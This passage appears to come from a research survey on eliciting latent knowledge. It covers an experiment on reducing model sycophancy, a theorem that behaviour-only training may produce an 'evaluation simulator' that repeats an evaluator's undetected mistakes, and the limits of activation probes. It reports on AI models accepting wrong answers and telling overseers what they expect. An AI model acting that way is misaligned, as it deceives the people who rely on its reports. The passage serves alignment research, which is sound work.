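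With the labels, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% without them and 47.6% with shuffled labels. The 21.6% average combines six training runs in which the model learned to respond strongly to the label and three in which it stayed about as sycophantic as before.

The test also required less generalization than it appears to. Whenever *s* is below 1, rejecting a wrong answer gets a higher reward than accepting it. About half of the training range therefore rewarded honesty, so the model only had to continue a pattern it had seen. With real blind spots, no evaluator in the training data would reward the correct answer to the questions that matter.

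The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea among the prize proposals, in which a model learns to imitate a series of increasingly careful evaluators. The model might learn to imitate an evaluator somewhat better than the best one in training, and that evaluator could still miss some tampering. Telling the model which evaluator produced each label doesn't remove this risk. The model may learn what kind of feedback tends to follow each description, and no feedback has followed a description of an ideal evaluator. Harris and colleagues' tasks were too simple to test this, since evaluators could easily tell what the right sum was.

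### A limit on training by behaviour alone

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that some of these difficulties are unavoidable for any method that judges a system only by its answers. In one of their examples, an AI system learns from an engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct. The engineer is always right during training, but the system is later given code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

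They describe such situations with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of causes and effects that also mark the system's decisions and its rewards. The theorem relies on these definitions:

- An agent is a rule that gives a policy, or way of answering, for every possible change in the environment's probabilities.
- An agent is robustly capable on a set of conditions if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward in each of them.
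- An answer is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable.
- An evaluation simulator gives the answer that the evaluator considers most probable. This is the human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be human.
- A training strategy consists of a reward that depends only on what the developers can observe, a way of collecting data, and a learning algorithm.
- A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either.

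Suppose the evaluator makes mistakes, but only outside the training conditions. According to the theorem, a strategy that is indifferent between all robustly capable agents may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare a reward for giving the true answer with a reward for matching the evaluator. During training, the evaluator's best guess is always the same as the best guess about the truth, so the two rewards favour the same policies. An agent that matches the evaluator under all conditions earns the highest possible reward in training, so it counts as robustly capable there, and an indifferent strategy may produce it. Once the evaluator starts making mistakes, the agent repeats them.

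If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern the agent can learn, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, because repeating the mistakes gets more reward than being honest. This second theorem needs extra assumptions, including that the agent's answers affect nothing except its reward. It doesn't apply to random mistakes, because an agent can't predict them.

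Both theorems assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. The counterexamples to complexity penalties came from predictors with concepts very different from ours, so Friedl and colleagues have shown that the ambiguity remains even without that difference. However, the main theorem concludes only that training may produce a simulator, and the proof doesn't show how likely this is. It also relies on the strong assumption that training is indifferent between networks that earn the same reward. Real training methods favour some of these networks over others, and they might happen to favour honest ones.

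Access to activations offers a way around the theorem, because the theorem defines an agent without reference to them. By that definition, two networks that answer identically under all conditions are the same agent, whatever happens inside them. An honest network and a simulator might give the same answer to every training question but compute it differently. A developer who could see the difference could reject the simulator, and the strategy would no longer be indifferent between the two. Friedl and colleagues mention feedback from interpretability methods only as future work and prove nothing about whether it would succeed.

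A probe fitted to human labels makes poor use of its access to the model's activations, because its training loss depends only on whether its outputs match the labels. The probe's outputs therefore have the same ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues found in an agent's answers. As with the agent, the problem is worse when labelling mistakes are predictable, because training then favours a probe that repeats them.

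In practice, probe training tends to favour prominent directions. To make it favour the model's own view for a good reason, a researcher would need evidence that the labels don't contain. For example, changing one direction might alter the model's predictions about what happens to the diamond, while changing another alters only its predictions about what people will say. To test this, the researcher would need to be able to change each direction separately, in a situation where the two kinds of prediction differ.
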